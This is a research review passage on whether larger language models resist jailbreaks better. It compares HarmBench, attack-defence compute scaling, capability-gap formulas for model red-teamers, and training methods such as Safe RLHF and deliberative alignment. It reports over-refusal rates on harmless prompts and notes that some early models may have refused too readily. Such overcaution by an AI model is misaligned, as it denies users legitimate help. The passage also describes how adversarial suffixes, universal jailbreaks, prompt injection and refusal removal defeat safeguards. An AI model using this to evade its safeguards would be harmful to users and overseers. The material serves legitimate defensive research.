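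The low R² is therefore weak evidence against a benefit from scale. It shows that GPQA scores are a poor predictor of which of two companies' models will be safer. Researchers need to compare models of different sizes within a family to learn what one company would gain in safety by making its model larger.

### Sizes within a family

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) had already compared robustness to attack across model sizes and families. It contains 510 harmful requests and a standard procedure for testing attacks. The researchers ran 18 attack methods on 33 models, and tested the effect of size with four of those methods on six families of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They found no correlation between size and robustness within families, but large differences in robustness between families. They presented this as a correction to Ganguli and colleagues, who had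 found that larger models trained with human feedback were harder to attack.

A weak model can look safe because it answers harmful requests badly, and HarmBench handles this problem better than many tests. For most requests, it counts an attack as successful if the model clearly tries to comply, even if the answer is wrong. For copyrighted text, however, the model has to reproduce the text. Attacks on those requests succeeded more often on the largest models, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the smaller ones couldn't recall the passages.

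Size made little difference between the two smaller versions of Llama 2-Chat. An attack that automatically searches for text that makes compliance likely succeeded in 31.8% of cases with 7 billion parameters and 30.2% with 13 billion, though the two models may be alike partly because both learned from the 70-billion-parameter model's answers. The researchers then used adversarial training on a different 7-billion-parameter model, training it on attacks found against it. After 16 hours on eight graphics processors, the same kind of attack succeeded in only 5.9% of cases. The training reduced this weakness far more than nearly doubling the size of Llama 2-Chat did. However, it helped less against attacks unlike the one it used, and HarmBench has no harmless requests to test for over-refusal.

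Al Hasan and Biswas reached a similar conclusion from their audit of 21 open models, which covers more than 7.1 million answers to prompts without jailbreaks. Their best evidence is the spread among models of nearly the same size. Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters complied with anywhere from 0% (Llama-2-7B and others) to 29.71% (DeepSeek-R1-7B) of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. Size can't account for that difference, so it must come from something else the developers did, most plausibly in training.

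The audit also found no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance. If safety work only made models refuse more, the models that complied with fewer harmful requests should have refused more harmless ones. Some developers evidently reduced both failures.

The audit has less evidence about size than its conclusion suggests, because only three model families include clearly different sizes. The table gives their results on OR-Bench.

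| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts complied with |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Qwen-2.5, 32B | 0.17% | 0.00% |
| Qwen-2.5, 72B | 0.32% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B | 0.13% | 15.69% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 3.67% | 0.46% |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 0.26% | 4.36% |

The larger DeepSeek model complied with about half as many toxic prompts as the smaller one, a difference well beyond the margin of error, and the improvement didn't come from refusing more. But it still complied nearly 100 times as often as Qwen-2.5-7B, which is less than a quarter of its size. The larger Llama model, by contrast, complied with more toxic prompts than the smaller one and refused fewer harmless ones. The two Llama models belong to different releases, so their training may explain the change. Llama-3.3-70B also judged the responses behind these figures,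 including its own. Qwen-2.5-7B's compliance rate was already so close to zero that a larger Qwen-2.5 model had almost no room to improve.

Al Hasan and Biswas also tested whether behaviour differs more between model families than within them. The test compares three generations of Llama with three of Qwen, and it doesn't bear on size because all six models have 7 or 8 billion parameters. Neither result reached the usual significance threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.07 for over-refusal and 0.14 for harmful compliance), which is unsurprising with three models in each family.

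Results also varied between generations of the same family. On ToxiGen, a benchmark of hateful statements about social groups, the over-refusal rate rose from 6.62% in Llama-2-7B to 17.08% in Llama-3-8B, then fell to 8.61% in Llama-3.1-8B. On OR-Bench, harmful compliance in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen models fell from 4.30% to 0.33% and then 0.16% over three generations. These changes weaken the claim that each family behaves consistently. The Qwen results also strengthen the claim that training matters more than size, because the models became much safer without getting larger.

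### Larger models often get more safety work

Developers have good reason to put the strongest safeguards on their most capable models, since those models could do the most harm. In its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which reports its tests of the model, Anthropic explains that it gave Sonnet 5 safeguards similar to those on older models because Sonnet 5 is much less capable at cyber tasks than its top model, Mythos 5. The UK AI Security Institute also observes that companies choose which systems get their most advanced protections.

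This makes any safety advantage of larger models hard to interpret. Opus 4.5 may have resisted attacks better than Haiku 4.5 because it was more capable, or because Anthropic worked harder to protect it. If extra work is the usual explanation, the weak correlation in the competitions is even stronger evidence against relying on scale. More capable models would have had both greater ability and more protection, yet resisted attacks only slightly better.

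The case for effort also has a weakness, because none of these studies compared robustness with a measure of effort such as staff hours, spending or the number of safety examples. The Institute has some inside knowledge because it works with developers to find and fix weaknesses. But for outsiders, the reasoning can become circular if the main sign that a company made an effort is that its model was hard to break. The comparison between biological misuse and other harm is less prone to this problem than the other comparisons, because some companies are known to have added protections specifically for biology.

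Safety effort and model size may also work together, as they seemed to when Krasnodębska and colleagues retrained two Llama models in 12 languages. Howe, Mckenzie and colleagues (2025) report in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* that larger models are not consistently more robust without explicit safety training, but size could still make such training more effective. If so, Davies is right that models don't become robust just by getting smarter, and the optimists are right that a larger model can benefit more from the same safety work.

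### Results from 2026

More recent models show little sign that capability alone has started to solve the problem. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute presented an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems. Gray Swan has continued to run its prompt-injection competition, most recently in August 2026 according to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

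When Dziemian and colleagues ran their collection of previously successful attacks on two generations of Google's models, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison favours Gemini 3 Pro, because some of the attacks came from people targeting Gemini 2.5 Pro and none from people targeting its successor. It also doesn't show whether the improvement came from greater capability or from changes Google made in training.

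Anthropic's system cards provide a longer series, and on plain harmful requests its most capable models have done slightly worse than weaker ones. Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, gave harmless responses to 97.84% of single requests that violated Anthropic's policies. That was 1.4 percentage points below the less capable Opus 4.6, according to *Section 8*, an online summary of part of the card. The share of harmful responses therefore nearly tripled, from about 0.8% to 2.2%.

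In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 performed about as well as its previous models on harmful requests and rarely refused harmless ones, with some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm. The much less capable Sonnet 5 also performed about as well as its predecessors. Mythos 5.1 followed in September. Anthropic found that it rarely over-refused but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. In longer conversations, it did about as well as Mythos 5.

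These rates did not keep falling as the models advanced, as they should have if capability reliably improved refusal. However, they were already low enough that changes in the test questions could have hidden a small improvement. The cards also report a company's tests of its own models, mostly with undisguised requests, so the results are better evidence about ordinary refusals than about jailbreaks.

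In several of these cases, specific work on the weakness did help. Anthropic largely dealt with the June regressions by changing the standing instructions that the model receives on claude.ai, and similar instructions improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests there. A jailbreak of Fable 5 had also prompted the US government to impose export controls. Poireault (2026) reported in July, in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, that Anthropic brought the model back with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers one known technique, so it provides little evidence about new ones. As of September, however, Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for the next version, Fable 5.1.

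Comparing Fable with Mythos separates the effect of safeguards from that of size more cleanly than any comparison between companies. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. So any difference in how easily people can misuse them in cybersecurity or biology comes from the safeguards and access rules. The arrangement also suggests that Anthropic doesn't expect refusals alone to be enough, even in its most capable public model.

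## Whether attackers gain as much from scale as defenders

Most comparisons so far have tested models of different sizes against similar attacks. But attackers can scale up too, by making more attempts, using a more capable model to write their attacks, or training a model for the purpose. If a developer makes its model three times harder to break while attackers' resources grow tenfold, the attackers are better off. So whether scaling favors defenders depends on how much each side gains from additional resources.

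### Why one attack strength is not enough

Howe and colleagues found that the attack success rate rises smoothly with the amount of computation the attacker spends. They fit the relationship with a straight line:

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=a\log_{10}\kappa+b$$

Here $\rho$ is the attack success rate, $\rho/(1-\rho)$ is the odds of success, and $\kappa$ is the attack compute. The odds are $10^b$ at one unit of compute, and each tenfold increase in compute multiplies them by $10^a$. When successes are rare, $\rho$ is close to $10^b\kappa^a$, a power law.

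Two models can differ in both constants. As a made-up example, suppose a smaller model has $a=0.5$ and $b=-1$, and a larger one has $a=1$ and $b=-2$.

| Attack compute | Success on the smaller model | Success on the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 9% | 1% |
| 100 units | 50% | 50% |
| 10,000 units | 91% | 99% |

Researchers who tested only at a budget of 1 unit would conclude that the larger model is much harder to break. Those who tested only at 100 units would find no effect of size, and those who tested only at 10,000 would find the larger model slightly easier to break. Each result would be correct for its budget but would not show how the two models compare in general.

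An attack run at a single strength can also succeed almost always or almost never, whatever the model's size. To avoid this, Howe and colleagues ran a stronger version of their main attack on some tasks than on others. Even when every attack succeeds, the effort required can differ. Xiu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, broke all 40 open models they tested, but the larger ones generally took more work.

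### Size without safety training

Howe and colleagues tested two model families, Pythia and Qwen2.5. Pythia is a set of ten research models trained on the same 300 billion tokens of public text. The versions they tested had from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, so the largest was about 1,500 times the size of the smallest. Ganguli and colleagues had compared three sizes, the largest 19 times the smallest. Qwen2.5 is newer and more capable than Pythia, but its developer has not released the training data. The tests used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

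The researchers turned most of these models into classifiers, which choose between two labels instead of writing an answer. They replaced each model's output layer and trained the model on 20,000 examples of a task. Two of the tasks were recognizing spam email and deciding whether a film review was positive. Two others, built from Bai and colleagues' data, were picking the more helpful or the more harmless of two conversations. The last two were simple tests of whether two passwords matched and which of two words was longer.

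The attacks added a short string of irrelevant text to the input. An attack succeeded if it changed a model's correct answer to a wrong one. Examples that a model got wrong without an attack did not count, so a weak model's ordinary mistakes couldn't make it look easier to attack.

Larger models resisted attacks much better on film reviews. The main attack succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% against the largest. Size didn't reliably help on spam, where going from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters raised the attack success rate. On the word-length task, size made no visible difference.

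Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam, and the results on helpfulness were unclear. The differences between sizes were also smaller than in Pythia, partly because the range of sizes was narrower. Howe and colleagues suspect it is also because larger models wrote much of the text that Qwen2.5 learned from. If so, the small models may have picked up some of the larger models' behaviour, as the smaller Llama 2-Chat models may have done.

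The comparison also depends on how one measures the attacker's effort. Larger Pythia models took more search steps to break than smaller ones, while Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took about the same number. Larger models in both families always took more total computation to attack, but this is partly because the attacker has to run the target at every step, and a larger model needs more computation to run.

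To remove that effect, Howe and colleagues divided the attack compute by the compute used to pretrain the target. Larger models still usually took more compute to attack relative to their pretraining compute, and $a$ was often smaller for them, so the attacker gained less from each increase in compute. There were exceptions on some tests. On the spam task, for example, one of the three attacks improved faster with compute against larger Pythia models than against smaller ones.

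In models without safety training, the benefit of size varied with the task, the model family and the attack. A developer could not have predicted from the film-review results that a larger spam filter would be no safer.

### What adversarial training adds

The researchers then trained the classifiers adversarially. In each round, they attacked the current version of the model, added 200 of the attacked examples to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from that pool and ordinary data. They did this with Pythia models of every size and Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters.

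Five rounds cut attack success on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved, so the spam filters, for example, did not become robust by labelling everything as spam.

Larger models needed fewer rounds, and therefore fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more computation because each round uses more in a larger model. Which matters more depends on what the developer is short of. If skilled people have to find each successful attack, examples are expensive and a larger model makes better use of them. If a program can generate attacks cheaply, the developer may care more about the cost of computation.

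Larger Pythia models reached the target with fewer examples at least partly because they often started out more robust. Adversarial training preserved this lead without widening it, so the saving in examples is weaker support for the optimistic case than it first appears. Among Qwen2.5 models, robustness differed less between sizes to begin with, and all of them improved at a similar rate.

To keep total computation similar across sizes, the researchers also trained the largest models for the fewest rounds, with only five for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model and 60 for the smallest. The experiments therefore show how quickly large models improve at first, but not how they would perform if trained for as many rounds as the small ones.

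### The balance of attack and defence compute

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues measured how much compute an attacker needed to succeed on 2% of inputs after different amounts of adversarial training. They plotted attack compute $A$ against defence compute $D$ with both axes on a logarithmic scale. A straight line on such a plot has the form

$$A=cD^s$$

where $s$ is the slope. With a slope of 1, doubling the defence compute would force the attacker to double the attack compute as well. In every model size they studied, the slope was below 1.

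For example, suppose the slope is 0.5, a number chosen only for illustration. If the developer uses ten times as much compute for adversarial training, the attacker needs $10^{0.5}$, or about 3.2, times as much compute to keep the success rate at 2%. To make the attacker need ten times as much, the developer would have to use a hundred times as much. If both sides used ten times as much, the attacker would have about 3.2 times the compute needed for a 2% success rate, and the success rate would rise above 2%.

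This result applies to a model of fixed size. The constant $c$ can change with size, and in these experiments the curves for larger models lay further up and to the left, where an attacker needs more compute relative to the defender's. A developer who switches to a larger model therefore gets a better curve, though its slope is also below 1.

Continuing with invented numbers, let $c$ be 1 for a small model and 4 for a larger one.

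| What the developer does | Defence compute | Attack compute needed for 2% success |
|---|---|---|
| Trains the small model | 100 | 10 |
| Trains the small model ten times as much | 1,000 | 32 |
| Spends the same larger amount on the larger model | 1,000 | 126 |

Training the small model more raises the compute an attacker needs 3.2-fold. Training the larger model instead raises it 12.6-fold, which exceeds the tenfold increase in the developer's compute. In this example, the attacker's compute would grow by a larger factor than the developer's whenever the larger model's curve was more than 3.2 times as high as the smaller one's. Howe and colleagues conclude that if the trend they observed continues, sufficiently large models could eventually take more compute to attack than to defend.

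That is a forecast from models with at most 12 billion parameters, and a shift that is steady over this range might slow or stop in larger models. The comparison also leaves out the cost of pretraining the larger model. A developer would often pay that anyway to get a more capable product, but one who wanted only a safer product would have to count it.

The developer does adversarial training once for all inputs, while the attack compute in these plots is the amount used to attack a single input. An attacker who wants only one harmful answer may still have enough compute, even if the attack takes much more than before. A universal jailbreak would reduce the compute needed per request, since the attacker could find it once and use it for many requests. Howe and colleagues optimized every attack separately for one input, so their results don't show how model size affects the compute needed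 to find a universal jailbreak.

Both sides can also change their methods. Howe and colleagues note that developers might find attacked examples with less compute than the study's search required, which could improve the slope for the defence. Davies said that in two years of testing leading models, the UK AI Security Institute's attackers had responded to each advance in defence with more sophisticated attacks. A slope measured with one attack and one defence may not hold for long once either side improves.

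### Attacks in places that training did not cover

During adversarial training, the added text always came at the end of the input. Howe and colleagues then placed it elsewhere to see whether the models had learned something more general.

When the adversarial text was 90% of the way through the input, the larger Pythia models kept most of their robustness on the spam task. Smaller models improved more slowly during adversarial training, and some stopped improving. When the text was at the very start, no model size was reliably robust. The researchers ran this second test only once per model because it was expensive, but the failure appeared across the whole range of sizes.

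This is close to what Wei and colleagues call mismatched generalization. Adversarial training taught the models to ignore misleading text in one position, but they still read text in every position. Larger models generalized further, as optimists about scaling would expect, but only to a position near the one used in training.

Howe and colleagues suggest that generalizing to less familiar attacks may simply need more scale, so a model much larger than 12 billion parameters might also handle attack text at the start of the input. Their results give this some support, because the required size varied with the difficulty of the task. Even the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model handled attack text near the end of the input on the spam task, but it failed on the much harder harmlessness task. Still, a developer could more easily fix the weakness to attacks at the start of the input by including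 such attacks in the training data.

Larger models did not always benefit more from training, either, and size did not make up for training on attacks that were too weak. When the researchers trained Pythia models on random strings and then tested them against the stronger attack, its success rate on small models fell from above 95% to below 75%, but larger models improved less. The researchers suspect that the small models learned simply to distrust strange text at the end of an input, which the larger models had less need to learn.

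The slope of the attack-defence balance was also worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training. This case is more realistic, since developers seldom know which attacks people will try.

### From classifiers to refusals

Only one of the seven tasks involved refusing. Howe and colleagues gave harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark to Qwen2.5 chat models, which had already had safety training. They attacked only the requests that a model had refused when asked plainly, and a GPT-4o model judged whether the attacked model then answered. The attack success rate fell steadily as the models got larger.

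The smallest model had refused only about 56% of the plain requests, compared with 98% for the largest. The requests it refused were probably the most obviously harmful ones, which should have made them easier to keep refusing under attack. It still complied more often than the larger models did, which makes the trend more convincing.

But the test can't show that size was the cause. Howe and colleagues attribute the trend to safety training, which they think works better in larger models, but they did not train these models themselves, so they could not hold that training fixed. They also tested only one model family and included no harmless requests, so some of the improvement may have come from the larger models refusing more requests of all kinds. They did not repeat the adversarial training on chat models, so the slope below 1 and the shift with size were found only in classifiers.

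Those findings apply most directly to the filters around a chat model, since a filter is a classifier. They suggest that a larger filter with adversarial training would be harder to fool, though an attacker who increased compute at the same rate would still succeed more often. The harmlessness task also resembles a reward model's comparison of two answers. However, no model reached 75% accuracy on that task even without an attack, so the task measures the robustness of a fairly unreliable judgement.

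Unlike these classifiers, a chat model has learned to follow instructions as well as to refuse, and many jailbreaks exploit the conflict between these objectives. A spam filter, for example, does not learn to follow instructions in the emails it checks. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about competing objectives. They are relevant to refusal mainly because a chat model, like a classifier, has to generalize from some attacks to others it has not seen.

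### When the attacker is a language model

Attackers in Howe and colleagues' experiments became stronger by searching for longer. In *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) studied attackers that are stronger because they are more capable. They had language models try to get harmful answers from other models by writing to them as human testers do, and tested more than 500 pairs of attacker and target, with 29 different targets.

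They measured the capability of both models by their scores on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult questions in many subjects. If $m_a$ is the attacker's score and $m_t$ the target's, both between 0 and 1, the capability gap is

$$\delta=\ln\frac{m_a}{1-m_a}-\ln\frac{m_t}{1-m_t}$$

A positive gap means the attacker is more capable. Each term is the logarithm of the odds of answering a question correctly. This scale stretches differences near the top, so going from 90% to 95%, which halves the number of mistakes, counts for more than going from 50% to 55%, which removes only a tenth of them.

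The attack success rate $p$ then follows a straight line on the same kind of scale:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=k\delta+b$$

The fit has $k=1.73$ and $b=-0.79$. An attacker score of 0.898 would equal the usual estimate of human experts' accuracy on MMLU, the older benchmark that MMLU-Pro extends.

| Target's score | Capability gap | $k\delta+b$ | Predicted attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 64% |
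| 0.898 | 0 | −0.79 | 31% |
| 0.95 | −0.77 | −2.12 | 11% |

When the target improves from 0.80 to 0.95, an attacker that succeeded on most requests now succeeds on about one in nine. Panfilov and colleagues infer that attackers whose ability doesn't change, such as human testers, may become ineffective against future models.

In the formula, doubling the target's odds of a correct answer divides the odds of a successful attack by $2^{1.73}$, or about 3.3, and doubling the attacker's odds of a correct answer multiplies them by the same number. If both improve equally, the success rate doesn't change. For two equally capable models it is 31%, whether both score 0.5 or both score 0.95. So by this formula, scaling helps a developer only while its model gets further ahead of the models attackers can use.

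Defenders' models may not get far ahead of attackers' models, even as the leading models improve, because attackers can use recent open models. In late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. It also found that people can cheaply remove the refusals from open models, so an attacker doesn't need a model that is willing to help from the start.

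A model that stays in use without changes would become easier to attack as attackers improve. For a target that scores 0.80, the formula predicts a success rate of 15% for an attacker at 0.70, 31% for one at 0.80 and 65% for one at 0.90. A developer who measured the 15% rate at release could find it badly out of date a year or two later.

These predictions assume that a high exam score makes a model better at attacking or resisting attack, but the connection is probably indirect. Panfilov and colleagues found that attackers' success correlated with high scores on the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro, which suggests that skill at persuasion may matter more than scientific knowledge. If that is right, a developer could make a model a better attacker by training it in persuasion, without making it more capable in general. Similarly, the UK AI Security Institute found that larger models shifted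 people's political opinions more, but that special training increased persuasiveness more than greater size did.

The formula is also less dependable near the top of the benchmark. Raising a target's score from 0.80 to 0.81 lowers the predicted odds of a successful attack by about 10%, while raising it from 0.95 to 0.96 lowers them by about a third. A few badly written questions could shift a very capable model's score by that much, so small errors in the test can greatly change the forecast for such a model.

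Human testers have so far done better than a simple reading of the forecast would suggest, since experts at the UK AI Security Institute had broken every system they had tested, including some that score very highly on science exams. This doesn't directly contradict the formula, which predicts how often attacks succeed, not whether a team working for hours will ever find a successful one.

### The early Llama models

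Several early Llama models did not fit the pattern. Attacks on them succeeded much less often than expected from their modest MMLU-Pro scores. Panfilov and colleagues link this to Meta's unusually heavy safety training of its early models.

Safety training can change $b$, the part of the success rate that doesn't depend on the capability gap. The paper also fits the line separately for individual targets, which allows for such differences. If heavy safety training lowered $b$ from −0.79 to −3, an equally capable attacker would succeed 5% of the time instead of 31%. To get the same protection from capability alone, a target would have to widen the gap by about 1.3, which for a model scoring 0.80 means reaching about 0.93. This example is only hypothetical, but it illustrates how training could offset a large disadvantage in capability.

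The outliers are therefore some of the paper's best evidence that safety effort matters, even though its main finding is about capability. However, some of the early models' resistance may have come from refusing too readily.

### Two very different values of R²

Panfilov and colleagues report an R² of 0.83 between a target's capability and its vulnerability. In a very different comparison, which tested leading models as agents, the UK AI Security Institute found an R² of 0.097.

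| | Panfilov and colleagues | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Language models | People in a public competition |
| Task | Get harmful answers in a chat | Make agents break their rules |
| Measure of vulnerability | Highest success rate reached on each target | Average success rate of a collection of attacks |
| Measure of capability | MMLU-Pro | GPQA |
| Models left out | Four early Llama models | None reported |
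| R² | 0.83 | 0.097 |

The excluded models explain part of the difference. The four early Llamas had low capability and strong resistance, the opposite of the general trend, so including them would lower the 0.83. Excluding them is reasonable for studying how capability matters among models with more typical safety training. But the Institute wanted to know whether capability predicts which models have good safeguards, and answering that requires including models with unusually good safeguards.

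The two measures of vulnerability also depend on different things. Panfilov and colleagues take the highest success rate on each target, which largely removes the effect of weak attackers. Much the same strong attackers probably achieve the highest rate on most targets, so the main thing that varies is the target's own capability. The R² of 0.83 therefore describes how closely vulnerability follows the target's score, not how well the capability-gap formula fits all the pairs of attacker and target.

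The Institute instead averaged over a fixed collection of attacks. This average mixes simple attacks, which a capable model may detect, with attacks that work on almost any model, so it could hide some of the relationship with capability.

The tasks also differed. Panfilov and colleagues' attackers had to persuade a model to give an answer it had learned to refuse, while many of the competition's attacks hid instructions in material that an agent was reading. A more capable model may be better at noticing that a conversation is heading toward harm but not much better at telling which instructions come from its user. The human attackers could also invent methods, while the language models were limited to set ones.

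GPQA may be a less suitable measure of capability for this purpose than MMLU-Pro, since it covers only difficult science questions. Davies called GPQA a flawed benchmark when presenting the Institute's result. MMLU-Pro covers many more subjects, including the social sciences that seemed to matter for attackers. Neither benchmark tests how well a model judges a user's intentions.

The range of models probably matters as well. Panfilov and colleagues chose models that varied widely in size and ability, while the competition concentrated on leading models, which are more alike. A narrower range lowers R² even if the underlying relationship is the same. If capability had the same effect in both groups and the other causes of variation were equally large, narrowing the range of capabilities to a third would lower R² from 0.83 to 0.35. The range would have to be nearly seven times narrower to lower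 R² to 0.097. So the similarity of leading models could explain a large part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

The results are compatible given these differences. When language models attack a wide variety of chat models, the more capable targets usually resist better. When people attack leading agents, an agent's science score is a weak predictor of which one is safest. In both cases, more capable models were harder to break on average, and the models came from several developers whose safety training differed. Some of the trend in Panfilov and colleagues' results may therefore reflect better safety training in newer models. Neither R² value measures what a developer would gain by making a model larger without changing its safety training, because both are based on benchmark scores, which better data and training can raise without any increase in size.

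## Whether different objectives or more safety training remove the failures

Wei and colleagues attribute jailbreaks to what training rewards and what it covers. If they are right, developers should reduce jailbreaks more by changing either of those than by enlarging the model. Wei and colleagues suggested that fully removing competing objectives may require building human values into pretraining instead of adding them afterwards. Developers have since tried many changes to training, but most have kept ordinary pretraining and changed the later stages.

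### A limit on harm instead of a fixed weight

Bai and colleagues weighed harmlessness against helpfulness with a multiplier that stayed the same throughout training. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, let the multiplier adjust itself. Their annotators judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The researchers trained a reward model $R$ on the first set of judgements and a cost model $C$ on the second. The cost is positive for answers that look harmful and negative for safe ones. The chat model then learns to solve

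$$\text{maximize } \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]+d\le 0$$

where a larger $d$ demands safer answers on average. To train a model on this problem, Dai and colleagues turn the limit into a penalty:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \big[-J_R(\theta)+\lambda J_C(\theta)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $J_R$ for the average reward and $J_C$ for the average cost plus $d$. Training alternates between updating the model and updating the multiplier:

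$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\lambda_k J_C(\theta_k)$$

with $\alpha$ as the step size. While the model exceeds the limit, $J_C$ is positive and $\lambda$ grows, so harm counts for more. Once the model meets the limit, $\lambda$ shrinks and helpfulness counts for more again.

This addresses competing objectives only where obeying and refusing conflict inside the reward. Dai and colleagues kept the KL penalty and a term that rewards the model for predicting text, although they used instruction data for the latter because they had no access to the pretraining text.

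The formula for the best policy shows how much the multiplier can do. Suppose a compliant answer scores $h$ higher than a refusal on helpfulness and $c$ higher on cost. Dai and colleagues divide the combined reward by $1+\lambda$, so if one ignores the text-prediction term, the reward gap in favour of refusing is

$$\Delta=\frac{\lambda c-h}{1+\lambda}$$

With invented values of $h=2$ and $c=3$, a multiplier of 0.5 gives a gap of −0.33, which favours complying. A multiplier of 4 gives a gap of 2, which favours refusing, and no multiplier can raise the gap above 3. If an attacker disguises the request so well that the cost model detects no harm, $c$ is zero and the gap is negative whatever the multiplier. So the method can resolve a conflict that the cost model detects, but it does nothing by itself about mismatched generalization.

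The researchers started from Alpaca-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters that gave harmful answers to 53.08% of their test prompts. After three rounds of training, it gave harmful answers to 2.45%. Human judges also found the final model much more helpful than the original. The model stayed the same size throughout, as the prediction requires.

Some of that improvement came from broader training data rather than the new objective. From the second round on, researchers attacked the model and added prompts that exposed new weaknesses. Their comparison of the adjustable multiplier with seven fixed ones is a better test of the objective. Very high or low fixed multipliers sacrificed one goal to the other, and moderate ones improved both goals less than the adjustable one did. The researchers used GPT-4 to judge these results and didn't report over-refusal separately.

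The limit also applies to the average cost. Dai and colleagues first required every answer to meet it, then relaxed this because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee it. With $d=3$, a model that gives 98 answers with a cost of −5 and two with a cost of 8 has an average cost of −4.74. This is well within the limit, but an attacker looks for the two high-cost answers.

### Teaching the model the policy

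OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) attributes many refusal failures to models having to infer the safety rules from labelled examples and having to answer without time to think. OpenAI's remedy was to teach reasoning models the text of its safety policies.

OpenAI first trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then gives a model safety-related prompts together with the relevant policy and records the reasoning and the answer. A reward model that can read the policy filters out poor examples. OpenAI deletes the policy from the prompts and trains the model on the remaining examples, so the model has to recall the rules and reason about them. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, the same reward model scores the answers.

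Having a model work out what a request means before applying a rule mostly addresses mismatched generalization, because the model then doesn't need safety examples in every form of text. In an example from OpenAI, o1, its first full reasoning model, decodes an encoded request in its reasoning, recognizes it as an attempt to get around the policy, and refuses.

The table gives results from the o1 system card, in which OpenAI (2024) compares its reasoning models with GPT-4o.

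| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses, difficult harmful requests | 71.3% | 92% | 93.2% |
| Safe responses, toxic conversations from real users | 94.5% | 98% | 95.7% |
| Harmless requests that look dangerous, answered | 92.4% | 94% | 94.8% |

Both failures became rarer, so o1 didn't become safer simply by refusing more. The smaller o1-mini did about as well as o1 on the difficult requests, which suggests that size mattered less there than what the two models had in common. Besides using the same safety method on both, OpenAI had trained them to reason at length about other subjects, and the system card doesn't separate the two effects.

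The improvement didn't extend to every kind of input. On harmful requests that combined text and images, the share of safe responses fell from 99% with GPT-4o to 96% with o1. But o1 answered 96% of the harmless requests that combined text and images, up from 48% with GPT-4o.

The blogger thezvi points out in *On Deliberative Alignment* that the jailbreaks in OpenAI's tests were designed against models without deliberative alignment, and that new ones could target the reasoning itself. Any fixed set of old attacks favours a new defence. Human testers who made fresh attacks on o1-preview still got through.

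In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on safety reasoning written by other models. The trained models learned to reason about the safety policy but still complied with some harmful requests. Many of these failures were inconsistent. When the researchers sampled eight answers to the same request, often more than half were safe.

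They then measured how far each answer's token probabilities had moved from those of the model before this training. The probabilities had moved less on average for harmful answers than for safe ones, which suggests that the harmful answers came from the earlier model's behavior. The formula for the best policy predicts something similar under a KL penalty, but this behavior persisted even though supervised fine-tuning has no such penalty. The researchers show this comparison for their smallest model on one benchmark, so it may not hold as clearly in larger models.

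Choosing the answer, out of the eight, whose internal state was least like the original model's lowered the attack success rate by an average of 28% to 35%, depending on the benchmark. But this required eight times the sampling and reduced scores on general tests. A larger teacher didn't reliably produce a safer student. These students learned from other models' reasoning, whereas OpenAI could use its own strongest models and far more training, so the results don't show how much of the problem remains in OpenAI's models.

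### Rewarding safe answers instead of refusals

A model that has to either comply or refuse must first decide what the user intends. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 gave full technical details in response to one request but refused another that asked for the same information in more suspicious wording. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) reports this example and describes how OpenAI changed its safety training for GPT-5, which is now based on whether the answer is safe rather than whether the request sounds malicious.

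It keeps most of deliberative alignment and replaces the reward. One model scores an answer's safety $s$ and another its helpfulness $h$, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is

$$r=h\times s$$

Helpfulness includes explaining a refusal well or offering a safe alternative. The scores below are invented.

| Answer to a borderline request | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
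| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General explanation without dangerous detail | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| The same, with one risky detail | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

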